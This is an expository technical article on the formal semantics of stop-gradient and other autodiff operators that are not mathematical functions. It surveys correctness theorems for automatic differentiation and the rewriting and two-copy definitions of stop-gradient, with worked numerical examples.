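# Formal semantics for stop-gradient and other operators in automatic differentiation that are not mathematical functions

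## What automatic differentiation computes, and which operators depart from it

Automatic differentiation, or autodiff, is a family of techniques for computing the derivatives of a function written as a computer program. Most neural networks are trained with it. The training program computes a number, the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing, and autodiff computes how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the loss.

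Machine-learning libraries also contain operators that deliberately override this calculation. The best known is stop-gradient, written sg(x), which returns x unchanged but counts as a constant when the software differentiates. No mathematical function behaves this way, so a program that contains stop-gradient has no obvious mathematical meaning, and it can be hard to tell what training with it optimises. Formal semantics, the part of computer science that assigns exact meanings to programs, is the natural place to look for such a meaning, and it also helps to work out what the training optimises.

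### Derivatives by the chain rule

The derivative of a function f at x is the number that (f(x + h) − f(x))/h approaches as h shrinks to zero. A function of several variables has one derivative for each variable, taken with the others held fixed, and the gradient ∇f is the list of these derivatives. The gradient points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly replaces the parameters w with w − η∇f(w), where η is a small step size.

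Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that every numerical program reduces to a sequence of elementary operations, such as products and logarithms, whose derivatives are known. Autodiff combines these derivatives using the chain rule, by which f(g(x)) has derivative f′(g(x))·g′(x), so it obtains the gradient without estimating any limit. The paper's worked example is the program y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), run at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

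| Step | Value | Forward mode: derivative of this step with respect to x₁ | Reverse mode: derivative of y with respect to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| x₂ | 5 | 0 | 1.716 |
| a = ln x₁ | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b = x₁x₂ | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| c = sin x₂ | −0.959 | 0 | −1 |
| y = a + b − c | 11.652 | 5.5 | 1 |

Forward mode fills its column from the top down. It replaces every number with a pair, the value v and a derivative v̇. The pair can be written as a dual number, v + v̇ε, where ε is a symbol whose square is zero. Multiplying v + v̇ε by u + u̇ε gives vu + (vu̇ + v̇u)ε, because the ε² term vanishes. The coefficient of ε is the product rule. To differentiate with respect to x₁, the program starts from the pairs (2, 1) and (5, 0). The product x₁x₂ becomes (10, 2·0 + 1·5) = (10, 5), and the last line gives the derivative, 5.5. A second run, starting from (2, 0) and (5, 1), would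 give the derivative with respect to x₂.

Reverse mode fills its column from the bottom up. The software first runs the program normally and records the steps (the forward pass), then goes back through the record (the backward pass). Each operation has a backward map, which takes the derivative of y with respect to the operation's output and returns the derivatives with respect to its inputs. Where a variable feeds several operations, the contributions add up. For example, x₂ receives 2 from the product and −cos 5, about −0.284, from the sine, for a total of 1.716. One backward pass computes the whole gradient, however many inputs there are. According to Baydin and colleagues, this typically takes two to three times as much computation as the original program, and always less than six times as much. That is why reverse mode, under the name backpropagation, became the standard way to train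 networks with millions or billions of parameters.

In both modes, each elementary operation has one piece of code for its value and another for its derivative, and the result is correct if the second always computes the derivative of the first. Some ordinary operations fail this condition at isolated points, such as the square root at 0, where the machine-learning library PyTorch falls back on conventions, according to its autodiff notes. More importantly, the software does not check that the two pieces of code match. In an example from the documentation of JAX, another such library, a function returns sin x for positive x and has a hand-written rule that sets its derivative to 2. JAX then returns 2.0 for the derivative at x = 1, where the true value is cos 1, about 0.54.

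### Stop-gradient

Stop-gradient is the simplest use of this freedom. Papers usually define it by two equations, sg(x) = x and ∂sg(x)/∂x = 0. *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026) still uses this definition.

The JAX documentation describes stop-gradient (sg) as the identity function, except that it blocks derivatives in both forward and reverse mode, including at every level of nested differentiation. At x = 3, the function x² has first derivative 6 and second derivative 2. With sg(x) in place of x, JAX returns 0 for both.

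In PyTorch the operator is called detach. According to the *torch.Tensor.detach* page, it returns a new tensor (an array of numbers) cut off from the record that the backward pass follows. The result "will never require gradient" and never carries forward-mode derivatives. The page gives no separate rule for nested differentiation, but "never" strongly suggests the same behaviour as in JAX.

The documentation for a third library, TensorFlow, recommends its stop-gradient for computations in which the programmer must "pretend that the value was a constant". Its example is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Large scores overflow when exponentiated, so the program first subtracts the largest score from all of them and wraps that maximum in a stop-gradient. This doesn't change the derivative, because subtracting the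 same number from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the path through the maximum would contribute nothing anyway. The operator's documentation gives no rule for nesting either. In TensorFlow's *Advanced automatic differentiation* guide, the derivative of z = x² + sg(y²) with respect to y is returned as "None", meaning no answer, rather than the number 0.

Unlike the softmax use, most uses of stop-gradient make the autodiff gradient differ from the derivative of the value the program computes. For example, consider L(x) = x·sg(x) at x = 3. In forward mode, x is the pair (3, 1) and sg(x) is the pair (3, 0), so the product is (9, 3·0 + 1·3) = (9, 3). In reverse mode, the backward map of multiplication sends 3 to each factor, but sg does not pass its 3 back to x. Both modes therefore give a loss of 9 and a gradient of 3. But the program's value at any x is x², whose derivative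 at 3 is 6. Running the program at 3.01 confirms this, since the value rises by 0.0601 to 9.0601, a slope of 6.01 over the step of 0.01.

At every x the software returns x, which happens to be the derivative of ½x². Gradient descent on L therefore still heads for zero, only at half the rate it would have on x². One should not read too much into this. With a single parameter, any continuous update rule is the derivative of something, and with two or more parameters that guarantee is gone. (What a second differentiation of x·sg(x) ought to give depends on which formal definition one adopts.)

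No function s from real numbers to real numbers does what sg does, because it would need s(x) = x and s′(x) = 0 at every x. The first equation makes s the identity, whose derivative is 1. The second makes s constant, and a constant function cannot equal 3 at 3 and 4 at 4. Both equations can hold at a single point, however. The constant function 3 has value 3 and derivative 0 at x = 3, and sg acts exactly like it when the program runs at x = 3. When the program runs at x = 4, sg acts like the constant function 4. The function that sg stands for therefore changes with the input that the software is differentiating with respect to.

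Stop-gradient corresponds to no mathematical function, so *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) treats formulas containing it as expressions in a formal calculus with its own rules. *Smooth markets* (2020) uses a separate symbol, ∇ with the subscript AD, for what the automatic differentiation software returns, because an f containing stop-gradient is "not strictly speaking a function".

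### Other operators of the kind

Stop-gradient is a special case of a custom derivative rule, but some custom rules agree with calculus. When JAX differentiates log(1 + eˣ) at x = 100, its standard rules multiply a number rounded to zero by one rounded to infinity and return "not a number". A hand-written rule that is algebraically equal to the standard one returns 1.0, which is correct to the printed precision.

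Straight-through rounding departs from the true derivative. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere and a network cannot learn through it. A straight-through estimator rounds in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity function in the backward pass. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* guide builds one from stop-gradient (sg) alone, as x − sg(x) + sg(round(x)). At x = 3.2, this expression has value 3.0 and autodiff gradient 1.0.

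Gradient reversal is the identity in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so it can be written as 2·sg(x) − x. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses it to train networks that must work on data from a new source, such as photographs from a different camera. One part of the network, the domain classifier, learns to tell the two sources apart, and the reversal makes the earlier layers learn features that defeat the classifier. The paper calls the layer a "pseudo-function" defined by two "(incompatible)" equations, then gives a pseudo-objective for ordinary gradient descent with a minus sign in front of the classifier's loss. That sign is wrong. Under the layer's two equations, gradient descent on this formula makes the classifier worse and the features easier to tell apart, the opposite of the updates the paper prescribes. A plus sign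 gives the prescribed updates. The mistake is easy to make because the reversal changes the formula's gradient but not its value.

Clipping inside the backward pass limits the size of the gradient. TensorFlow's guide applies such an operator to v² at v = 2, where the derivative is 4. The operator cuts the incoming gradient from 1 to 0.5, so the software returns 2. JAX's documentation introduces the same trick as "a step away from mathematics", and clipping departs further than the other operators in one respect, because it is not linear. A true backward map is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output. Stop-gradient, reversal and straight-through rounding keep this property because they multiply the incoming gradient by a fixed number (0, −1 and 1 respectively), but no fixed number can reproduce clipping.

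Random sampling can make automatic differentiation depart from the derivative even when no one has written a special rule. Suppose a program tosses a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and the loss is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected loss is θ, so its derivative is 1. If the software receives only the outcome of the toss, a plain number, it returns 0. Surrogate losses are designed to restore the missing term. Sometimes programmers want the sample treated as fixed. TensorFlow's documentation lists, as one use of stop-gradient, training Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, by contrastive divergence, where the gradient must not flow back into the procedure that generated the samples.

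### Loss value, autodiff gradient and objective

In ordinary training, the program prints the value of a formula, the software returns the derivative of that same formula, and the programmer wants to lower it. With any of the operators above, these can involve different formulas, so it helps to distinguish the loss value, the autodiff gradient, and the objective, which is the quantity that training is supposed to improve.

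All three differ in temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much future reward a situation promises. After each step, the method moves the estimate for the previous state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimate for the new state. In the JAX guide's example, the estimate is the dot product θ·s of a parameter vector θ = (0.1, −0.1, 0) and a vector s describing the state. The old state is (1, 2, −1), the new one is (2, 1, 0), and the reward is 1, so the old estimate is −0.1, the target is 1.1, and the gap is 1.2. The program computes −½ times the squared gap, which is −0.72, and adds the autodiff gradient to θ. Without a stop-gradient, that gradient is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2). With a stop-gradient around the target, it is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2), which is the update the method prescribes. Both programs compute the same loss value, but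 they move the first parameter in opposite directions. The objective is presumably accurate prediction of reward, which neither program computes, and the guide adds that the prescribed update is not the gradient of any loss function.

Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, use the term semi-gradient for updates that, like this one, differentiate the loss through only some occurrences of the model. They warn that a stop-gradient can change whether training converges and what it converges to.

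*More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) shows how far a detached gradient can differ from the ordinary one in a large model, Gemma-4-12B, a language model that also takes images. Small numerical noise was enough to spoil the ordinary gradient. A detach in three middle layers let the gradient withstand some 10 to 30 times more noise, but it also changed the gradient's direction. Over five prompts, the cosine between the detached and ordinary gradients (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, though the ordinary gradient is so fragile that it is an unreliable reference. The paper also notes that, as the step size shrinks, the ratio of the actual change in the loss to the change predicted from the gradient tends to 1 for a true gradient. For a detached gradient, it tends to the length of the true gradient divided by that of the detached one, times their cosine.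 For x·sg(x) at 3, that ratio is 6/3 = 2.

### What a formal semantics would have to provide

An operational semantics defines a program's meaning by the steps it takes when it runs. A denotational semantics assigns each program a mathematical object, such as a function, built from the objects for its parts. Abadi and Plotkin (2019), in *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language*, gave both for a small language with a built-in differentiation operator. In the operational semantics, the operator runs the program at a given input, records the elementary operations, differentiates the record by the chain rule and evaluates the result. In the denotational semantics, it is the derivative from calculus. They proved that the two agree, but they had to design the language to exclude programs such as "if x = 0 then 0 else x". That program computes the identity, whose derivative is 1, but at x =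 0 the record contains only the constant 0, so differentiating it gives 0.

An operational semantics for stop-gradient (sg) is easy to define, and JAX's documentation comes close to giving one. A denotational semantics is harder. If a program's meaning is the function it computes, then x·sg(x) and x·x have the same meaning and should have the same derivative. But at x = 3, automatic differentiation gives 3 for the first and 6 for the second. A program's meaning must therefore include more than the mapping from inputs to outputs. It could be a forward map paired with a backward map, as in *Kan Extension Transformers* (2026), where stop-gradient keeps the forward map and sets the backward map to zero. Or the language could have a separate type for numbers whose derivatives it does not track, which is how *ADEV* (2022) treats the operator.

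Either way, the semantics needs a rule for when one may replace an expression by its value. The expression x − sg(x) is always 0, but replacing it with 0 before differentiating changes its derivative from 1 to 0. *Storchastic* (2021) finds a contradiction of this sort in an earlier notation that did not state the rule. The semantics must also specify how these operators behave under nested differentiation, which only JAX's documentation addresses explicitly. A semantics that correctly predicts the 3 still describes only the software. Understanding what training does with that 3 also requires a proof that it is the derivative of some function one can name, in this case ½x², or that no such function exists.

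## What has been proved about automatic differentiation, and why stop-gradient falls outside the proofs

Several theorems give conditions under which automatic differentiation returns the true derivative of the function a program computes. They differ in the programming languages they cover and in how they treat points where no derivative exists, but they all assume that each elementary operation's derivative code computes the derivative of its value code, at least at almost every input. Stop-gradient (sg) has the value code of the identity function, whose derivative is 1, but its derivative code returns 0. None of the theorems therefore applies to a program that contains it.

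### Programs built from smooth operations

The language of Abadi and Plotkin has real numbers, tuples, conditionals, recursive functions and an operator for reverse-mode differentiation, which programs can nest. Their theorem has three hypotheses:

- Every elementary operation is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order wherever it is defined.
- Every elementary operation comes with a second operation that computes its reverse derivative.
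- Every condition in an "if" is continuous. The inputs that make it true form an open set (one that contains a small region around each of its points), and so do the inputs that make it false.

The test x = 0 breaks the last rule because a single point is not an open set. The test x < 0 also breaks it, because it is false at 0 but true just below 0. The language instead offers a version of < that is undefined when its two sides are equal. This affects relu(x), one of the most common functions in neural networks, which is 0 for negative x and x for positive x. The function has no derivative at 0, where its graph has a kink, and in this language it has no value there either.

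Under these hypotheses the operational and denotational semantics agree, meaning that a program terminates with a value if and only if the denotational semantics assigns it that value. Since differentiation is part of the language, the theorem covers derivatives of every order.

The software differentiates a record of the elementary operations that the program performed. This record gives the right value at the input where the program ran, but a derivative also depends on neighbouring inputs. The delicate part of Abadi and Plotkin's proof is therefore showing that the record computes the same function as the program on an open set around that input. Continuous conditions guarantee this, because a small enough change of input cannot switch the branch. The condition in "if x = 0 then 0 else x" is not continuous, and the record made at 0 matches the program only at 0.

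The rest of the proof is an induction over the record using the chain rule, and it requires the reverse derivative supplied with each operation to be correct. Since sg returns its input unchanged, its correct reverse derivative would pass the incoming number on unchanged. The supplied one returns 0 instead, so the induction fails.

### Programs with ordinary branches

A programmer would expect relu to be defined at 0. *Automatic Differentiation in PCF* (Mazza and Pagani, 2020) keeps the ordinary tests and studies how often autodiff fails. Its language can express any computation and, unlike Abadi and Plotkin's, lets functions take other functions as arguments. Mazza and Pagani proved that both forward and reverse mode return the gradient wherever it exists, except on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no length on a line and no area in a plane, and a point drawn at random from a distribution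 with a density has probability zero of landing in it.

In the proof, an input is stable if a single program without branches or recursion reproduces the run at every input in some region around it. At stable inputs, autodiff returns the derivative wherever it exists, and the unstable inputs have measure zero. If the elementary operations are only constants, addition and multiplication, every input where autodiff fails is a solution of one of countably many non-trivial polynomial equations. The theorem assumes that the elementary operations have some regularity and that the derivative symbol for each one equals its true derivative wherever that exists.

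Autodiff gives the wrong derivative for relu(x) − relu(−x) at x = 0. The expression equals x for every x, so its derivative is 1. Under the usual convention that relu′(0) = 0, however, the chain rule gives relu′(0) + relu′(0) = 0 at x = 0. The answer is right everywhere else. With two variables, autodiff can fail along whole lines, though these still have zero area. For example, the program "if xy = 0 then 0 else xy" computes xy, whose gradient is (y, x), but autodiff returns (0, 0) everywhere on both axes.

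### Kinks

Automatic differentiation needs a correctness proof even when a function in the program, such as relu, has only one point where it isn't differentiable. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) show in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* that the function before it can send many inputs to that point. If f(x) = ½ for every x, and g has its kink at ½, then f sends every input to the kink. They also construct two continuous functions, each differentiable almost everywhere, whose composition has no derivative on a set of measure ½.

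They therefore work with a narrower class, the piecewise analytic functions. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. A function is piecewise analytic if its domain splits into at most countably many pieces, with boundaries described by analytic functions, and it follows an analytic formula on each piece. Practically every operation in machine-learning libraries qualifies. Differentiating the formula on each piece gives an intensional derivative of the function. For relu, the pieces x > 0 (with formula x) and x ≤ 0 (with formula 0) give relu′(0) = 0. The point 0 could also be a piece of its own, with formula c·x for any number c, so every number is an acceptable value of relu′(0).

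Intensional derivatives obey the chain rule at every input and equal the ordinary derivative at almost every input. Lee and colleagues proved that if each operation's derivative rule is an intensional derivative of that operation, then autodiff computes an intensional derivative of the whole program. In the example with f(x) = ½, the arbitrary number c is multiplied by f′(x) = 0, so any finite c gives the correct derivative, 0, but an infinite c gives "not a number". TensorFlow and PyTorch gave the square root an infinite derivative at 0, so they returned "not a number" as the derivative of √(0·x) at every x, even though the function is always 0.

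No choice of the value c for relu′(0) removes autodiff's errors at single points. The function relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its derivative at 0 is 1, but autodiff returns 2c, which is correct only if c = ½. The function relu(relu(x)) − relu(x) is always 0, so its derivative at 0 is 0, but autodiff returns c² − c, which is −¼ when c = ½.

Stop-gradient does not fit this framework. Every intensional derivative of the identity function equals 1 at almost every input, so the rule that returns 0 everywhere is not one of them. When the program runs at x = 3, sg behaves like the constant function 3, which suggests making the point 3 a piece with the formula "3" and treating every other point the same way. Each of these pieces is legitimate, but there would be one for every real number, and the definition allows only countably many.

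Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels instead assign each input a set of gradients rather than a single one. The main requirement for these sets to form a conservative field is that, at almost every moment along a path, the function changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the path's velocity with every vector in the set. For relu, the set can be {0} on the left, {1} on the right and the whole interval [0, 1] at the kink. A path that passes through the kink spends no time there, and a path that rests there has velocity zero, so the extra vectors do not break the requirement. Bolte and Pauwels proved, as Lee and colleagues recount, that autodiff computes conservative fields for a broad class of functions, and that these fields agree with the ordinary derivative almost everywhere. Stop-gradient fails the requirement because, along a path that moves at speed 1, the value of sg(x) changes at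 rate 1 at every moment, while the dot product with its autodiff gradient is 0.

Both theories allow the wrong answer 0 for relu(x) − relu(−x) at 0. The Clarke subdifferential, an older and stricter notion, contains the limits of the true gradients at nearby points and everything between them. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example 2relu(x) − ⅓relu(−x). Its slope is ⅓ to the left of 0 and 2 to the right, so the Clarke set at 0 is [⅓, 2], but autodiff returns 0. Gradient descent that started exactly at 0 would stay there, although the function is strictly increasing. Some methods always return a member of the Clarke set, but according to *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022), the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which makes them impractical for a large network.

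Park, Chun and Lee (2024), in *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?*, showed that ordinary autodiff always returns a member of the Clarke set if the network processes one example at a time and each unit with a kink has its own bias, an adjustable number added to the unit's input. A tiny change in the biases can then move each unit off its kink, to whichever side matches the derivative that autodiff used. Without separate biases, or with two or more examples at a time, autodiff returns a value outside the set for some networks. In their experiments, units often landed exactly on kinks during training, even though such points have measure zero, but autodiff still almost always returned a member of the Clarke set.

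*λ_S* (Sherman, Michel and Carbin, 2020) presents a language that returns intervals. Its semantics is computable, meaning that when a result is a single number, the implementation can narrow the interval around it to any width the user asks for. The derivative of relu at 0 is instead the whole interval [0, 1], and a request for anything narrower never finishes. An interval is still more useful than an undefined derivative. One example program integrates relu(x − c) over x from 0 to 1 and differentiates the result with respect to c at 0.6. The integral passes over the kink, but a bounded error at one point adds nothing to it, so the implementation returns an interval around the correct answer, −0.4. The paper also proves that derivatives in the language are always compatible with how the values change, which rules out an identity function with derivative 0.

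The accounts give different answers for relu(x) − relu(−x) at 0, where the true derivative is 1:

| Account | Derivative at 0 |
|---|---|
| Abadi and Plotkin | None, because the expression has no value at 0 |
| Mazza and Pagani | 0, an error inside the measure-zero set |
| Lee and colleagues | 0, a valid intensional derivative |
| Bolte and Pauwels | 0, a member of a valid set such as [0, 2] |
| Sherman and colleagues | The interval [0, 2], by adding [0, 1] to itself |

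### Machine numbers

The almost-everywhere theorems are about real numbers, but a computer can store only finitely many numbers, and a finite set has measure zero. Autodiff could therefore be wrong at every number a computer can store without contradicting these theorems.

One can write such a program using only relu and arithmetic. For a fixed number a, the expression relu(x − a) − relu(a − x) − (x − a) is 0 for every x. With relu′(0) = 0, its autodiff gradient is −1 at x = a and 0 elsewhere. Adding one such expression to x for each machine number a gives a program that returns x but, like stop-gradient, has an autodiff gradient of 0 at every machine number.

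Real networks have far fewer kinks than that. Park, Chun and Lee report, from earlier work, that the share of machine-number inputs at which autodiff does not return the derivative is close to zero for many networks, though it can approach one in a network with very many kinks. For networks with bias parameters, autodiff returns the derivative wherever the network is differentiable in its parameters.

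That analysis restricts the parameters to machine numbers but still assumes exact arithmetic. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, also account for rounding, and study gradients with respect to the network's input rather than its parameters. They proved that one can choose the values and the autodiff gradients almost independently, and some seven-layer network will have both. This holds for relu and also for smooth functions such as tanh, so kinks do not cause this near-independence.

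The construction adds two networks, one with the chosen values and an autodiff gradient of exactly 0, and one with value 0 and the chosen gradient. If the chosen values are those of the identity function, the first network is another stop-gradient built from ordinary layers. These networks contain a detector for every possible input, and nothing suggests that training would produce such networks. But the theorem means that, in floating-point arithmetic, a network's values alone do not determine its autodiff gradient.

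### The step that fails for stop-gradient

Mazza and Pagani's theorem reduces the problem to programs without branches or recursion, but those programs still need a correctness proof. If functions can take other functions as arguments, a standard method is a proof by logical relation. A logical relation is a condition that one defines separately for each type of expression. One then shows that every construct of the language preserves it.

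Forward mode computes with pairs (v, v̇). In Mazza and Pagani's formulation, an elementary function g becomes the map from (v, v̇) to (g(v), g′(v)·v̇). In a program with a single real input t, each intermediate number is some function f of t, and the condition is that the software computes the pair (f, f′) in place of f. An expression that stands for a function satisfies the condition if it turns correct pairs into correct pairs.

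The proof then checks each construct in turn:

- The input is the function f(t) = t, and the software starts it as (t, 1), which is correct because the derivative of t is 1.
- A constant c becomes (c, 0), which is also correct.
- Multiplication takes (f, f′) and (h, h′) to (fh, fh′ + f′h). By the product rule, the second entry is the derivative of fh.
- Sine takes (f, f′) to (sin f, cos f · f′), which is correct by the chain rule.
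- Applying a function to an argument preserves the condition by definition. For example, an expression that applies its argument F twice, as F(F(x)), needs no derivative rule of its own. If F turns correct pairs into correct pairs, so does F applied twice.

By induction, every program built from these parts satisfies the condition. If the whole program computes P(t), the software returns (P, P′).

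Stop-gradient maps (f, f′) to (f, 0). Its value is still f, so the condition requires (f, f′), and this step of the proof works only if f′ = 0. The condition therefore holds when sg is applied to a quantity that does not depend on the input, but there sg changes nothing. Applied to the input itself, sg turns (t, 1) into (t, 0). For t·sg(t), multiplication then correctly applies the product rule to this wrong pair and returns (t², t) instead of the required (t², 2t).

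The failed step removes the guarantee, but the final gradient can still be right. The softmax gradient is right despite its stop-gradient, though showing this takes a separate argument for that program. Weakening the condition to mention only values would let stop-gradient pass, but the theorem would no longer establish anything about derivatives.

### Equal values, unequal derivatives

In Abadi and Plotkin's denotational semantics, the derivative of an expression depends only on the function the expression computes, so two expressions for the same function are interchangeable, even inside a differentiation operator. Sherman and colleagues point out that in their language, too, one can substitute equal expressions for each other inside any larger expression. Programmers and compilers rely on this rule when they replace a + a with 2a, or a − a with 0. The two expressions must agree throughout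 a region, not just at one input. For example, x² and 3x are both 9 at x = 3, but their derivatives there are 6 and 3.

In a language with stop-gradient, two programs can return the same value at every input and still have different derivatives under automatic differentiation. For example, x − sg(x) and 0 are equal for every x, but automatic differentiation gives a derivative of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A compiler that rewrites the first to the second before differentiation therefore changes what the training program does.

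For example, a compiler that treated sg as the identity function would simplify straight-through rounding, x − sg(x) + sg(round(x)), to round(x), whose gradient is 0 almost everywhere. The loss at the first step would be the same, but parameters that influence the loss only through x would receive no updates. A test that compares loss values at fixed parameters would not catch the mistake.

The same simplification is harmless after differentiation if the result won't be differentiated again, because then only the value of sg matters. A compiler can therefore differentiate before simplifying, or treat sg as an operation to which the usual algebraic rules do not apply. Some rules still hold, such as replacing sg(x) + sg(y) with sg(x + y), because both expressions have the same value and derivative 0. For a single forward-mode differentiation, two expressions are interchangeable if they give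 the same result for every pair (v, v̇), not merely for every v.

Rounding weakens the substitution rule even for programs without stop-gradient. In an example from Park, Park and Hwang, a program can multiply a vector by the matrix B and then by A, or just once by the product AB. Even if both versions define the same function, their autodiff gradients can differ because the intermediate roundings differ. In ordinary networks the discrepancy should be about the size of a rounding error, whereas replacing x − sg(x) with 0 removes the whole gradient.

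### A few inputs, or almost all of them

For relu(x) − relu(−x), autodiff is wrong only at x = 0. For x·sg(x), whose value is x², it returns x instead of 2x, so its result differs from the derivative at every nonzero x.

More generally, if a program uses only analytic operations and stop-gradient, with no branches or kinks, then on a connected domain the stop-gradient either never changes the gradient, as in softmax, or changes it at almost every input. This is because the true gradient of the program's value and its autodiff gradient are both analytic functions of the input, so their difference is too, and an analytic function on a connected domain is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

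The usual reasons for not worrying about kinks therefore do not apply to stop-gradient. Random initial parameters make it unlikely that training starts at a kink, and a small change of input usually moves the program off one, but with stop-gradient the neighbouring inputs have the same problem. Considering only Mazza and Pagani's stable inputs does not avoid the problem either. The program x·sg(x) has no branches, so every input is stable, yet autodiff differs from the derivative everywhere except at x = 0.

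The discrepancy is also deliberate, since someone who writes x·sg(x) usually wants the gradient x and would consider 2x wrong. A useful correctness theorem for stop-gradient therefore has to compare the autodiff gradient with something other than the derivative of the value the program computes.

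## Formal definitions of stop-gradient

Three kinds of formal definition specify the autodiff gradient of a program with stop-gradient (sg). The first consists of rules for rewriting expressions that contain sg. The second gives the loss two copies of its parameters and differentiates with respect to only one. The third pairs every operation with a backward map that need not be its derivative. All three give x·sg(x) the value x² and the autodiff gradient x, but they do not all give it the same second derivative.

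### Rewriting rules

*Storchastic*, a framework for estimating gradients in programs that draw random samples, defines stop-gradient in a way that repairs an earlier notation. The notation came from DiCE, an older method for the same problem, which relies on the expression

box(a) = exp(a − sg(a)).

The value of box(a) is always exp(0) = 1, so multiplying a loss by it leaves the loss value unchanged. The derivative of box(a) is box(a)·∇a, so the multiplication does change the gradient. DiCE's notation expresses these facts with two kinds of equality, an ordinary equals sign and an arrow, ↦, which means "evaluates to":

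- box(a) ↦ 1
- ∇box(a) = box(a)·∇a

The notation came without a rule on whether one may apply ↦ inside a derivative. If so, the same expression can evaluate to two different values. When a is 3θ, replacing box(3θ) with 1 inside the derivative gives ∇box(3θ) ↦ ∇1 = 0, but using the second rule first gives ∇box(3θ) = box(3θ)·3 ↦ 3.

*Storchastic* replaces ↦ with an operator that stands for running an expression forward. The paper draws it as an arrow over the expression, and in plain text one can write it as eval(E). It obeys these rules:

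- eval(sg(a)) = eval(a).
- eval(a + b) = eval(a) + eval(b), and likewise for products and powers.
- eval(c) = c if c is a constant or a variable.
- eval(eval(a)) = eval(a).

Differentiation follows the usual rules of calculus, plus ∇sg(a) = 0. A library differentiates E first and then evaluates the result, so the derivative it returns is eval(∇E). The order matters because eval(∇sg(x)) = eval(0) = 0, while ∇eval(sg(x)) = ∇x = 1. DiCE's contradiction disappears because only eval(box(a)) equals 1, not box(a) itself, and no rule allows replacing box(a) with its evaluation inside a ∇.

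For x·sg(x), the rules give:

| | Before evaluation | After evaluation | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x·sg(x) | x² | 9 |
| First derivative | 1·sg(x) + x·0 = sg(x) | x | 3 |
| Second derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0 in the last row agrees with what JAX returns for nested derivatives.

No ordinary function fits this table. A function with value x² has first derivative 2x, not x, so the first two rows conflict. The two derivative rows also conflict with each other, because every function with first derivative x has second derivative 1.

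Two expressions can therefore have the same value and first derivative but different second derivatives. For example, ½x² + ½sg(x²) and x·sg(x) both have value x² and first derivative x, but the second derivative is 1 for the former and 0 for the latter. Gradient descent takes the same steps on both. Newton's method, which divides the first derivative by the second to choose its step, reaches x = 0 in one step on ½x² + ½sg(x²) but divides by zero on x·sg(x).

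This is why *Storchastic* defines two expressions as equivalent under evaluation only if eval(∇ⁿE) is the same for both at every order n ≥ 0. Softmax with a stop-gradient around the maximum is equivalent to plain softmax in this sense, because the detached number has no effect on the result. The paper also proves that box(a + b)·f is equivalent to box(a)·box(b)·f, just as e^(a + b) = e^a · e^b. The two sides are not equal before evaluation, since no rule turns sg(a + b) into sg(a) + sg(b).

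By a related definition, a single expression is identical under evaluation if eval changes neither the expression nor any of its derivatives. Every expression without stop-gradient satisfies this condition. An expression can have the right value and still fail it. For example, box(2x)·f(x) evaluates to f(x), but its derivative evaluates to f′(x) + 2f(x) rather than f′(x).

Equivalence at every order also suggests a denotational semantics in which the meaning of an expression in x is the list of all its evaluated derivatives, starting with its value. The variable x means (x, 1, 0, 0, …). Stop-gradient keeps the first entry and sets the others to 0, so sg(x) means (x, 0, 0, 0, …). Applying the product rule repeatedly to these two lists gives (x², x, 0, 0, …), the meaning of x·sg(x). For an ordinary function, each entry in the list is the derivative of the one before. With stop-gradient, this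 no longer has to be true, but the rest of the arithmetic stays the same.

With this notion of meaning, one can again substitute equals for equals. If two expressions have the same list, putting either into a larger sum, product, smooth function or stop-gradient gives the same list for the whole. A compiler could therefore treat a rewrite as safe only if the old and new expressions have the same list. This test would rule out replacing x − sg(x), whose list is (0, 1, 0, …), with 0, whose list is (0, 0, 0, …).

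*Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* uses the same arrow with slightly different rules. *Storchastic* lists only sums, products and powers, so strictly its rules do not cover a sine. The particle-filtering version lets evaluation pass through any fixed differentiable function. It also states that eval(∇E) = ∇E only if E contains no stop-gradient. The gradient operator returns an expression rather than a number, so one can apply it again, which is how the calculus describes repeated autodiff.

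To find out what a program's gradient is, one pushes ∇ inwards until it has passed every stop-gradient, and then evaluates. The paper does this for importance weights, which correct for drawing samples from a convenient distribution q instead of the intended distribution p. The usual weight for a sample is w = p/q, where both probabilities can depend on the parameters. The paper's version is v = p/sg(q). Pushing the gradient inwards gives

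∇log v = ∇v/v = (∇p/sg(q))·(sg(q)/p) = ∇p/p = ∇log p.

The same calculation for w gives ∇log p − ∇log q. The two weights have the same value, p/q, but the gradient of log v does not contain q.

### Two copies of the parameters

Shen and colleagues define stop-gradient without any special algebra, by replacing the parameters θ with a separate variable θ′ wherever θ occurs inside a stop-gradient in the loss. The result is an ordinary function O(θ, θ′) with no stop-gradients. The loss value is O(θ, θ), and the autodiff gradient is the partial derivative of O with respect to its first argument, evaluated at θ′ = θ. In a direction h, this is the derivative of O(θ + εh, θ) with respect to ε at ε = 0.

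For x·sg(x), the function is O(a, b) = ab. Its derivative with respect to a is b, which becomes x when both arguments are set to x. At x = 3, the software in effect differentiates 3a, which has the correct value of 9 at a = 3 and has slope 3. At x = 4, it differentiates 4a. This makes precise the idea that sg stands for a different constant function at each input.

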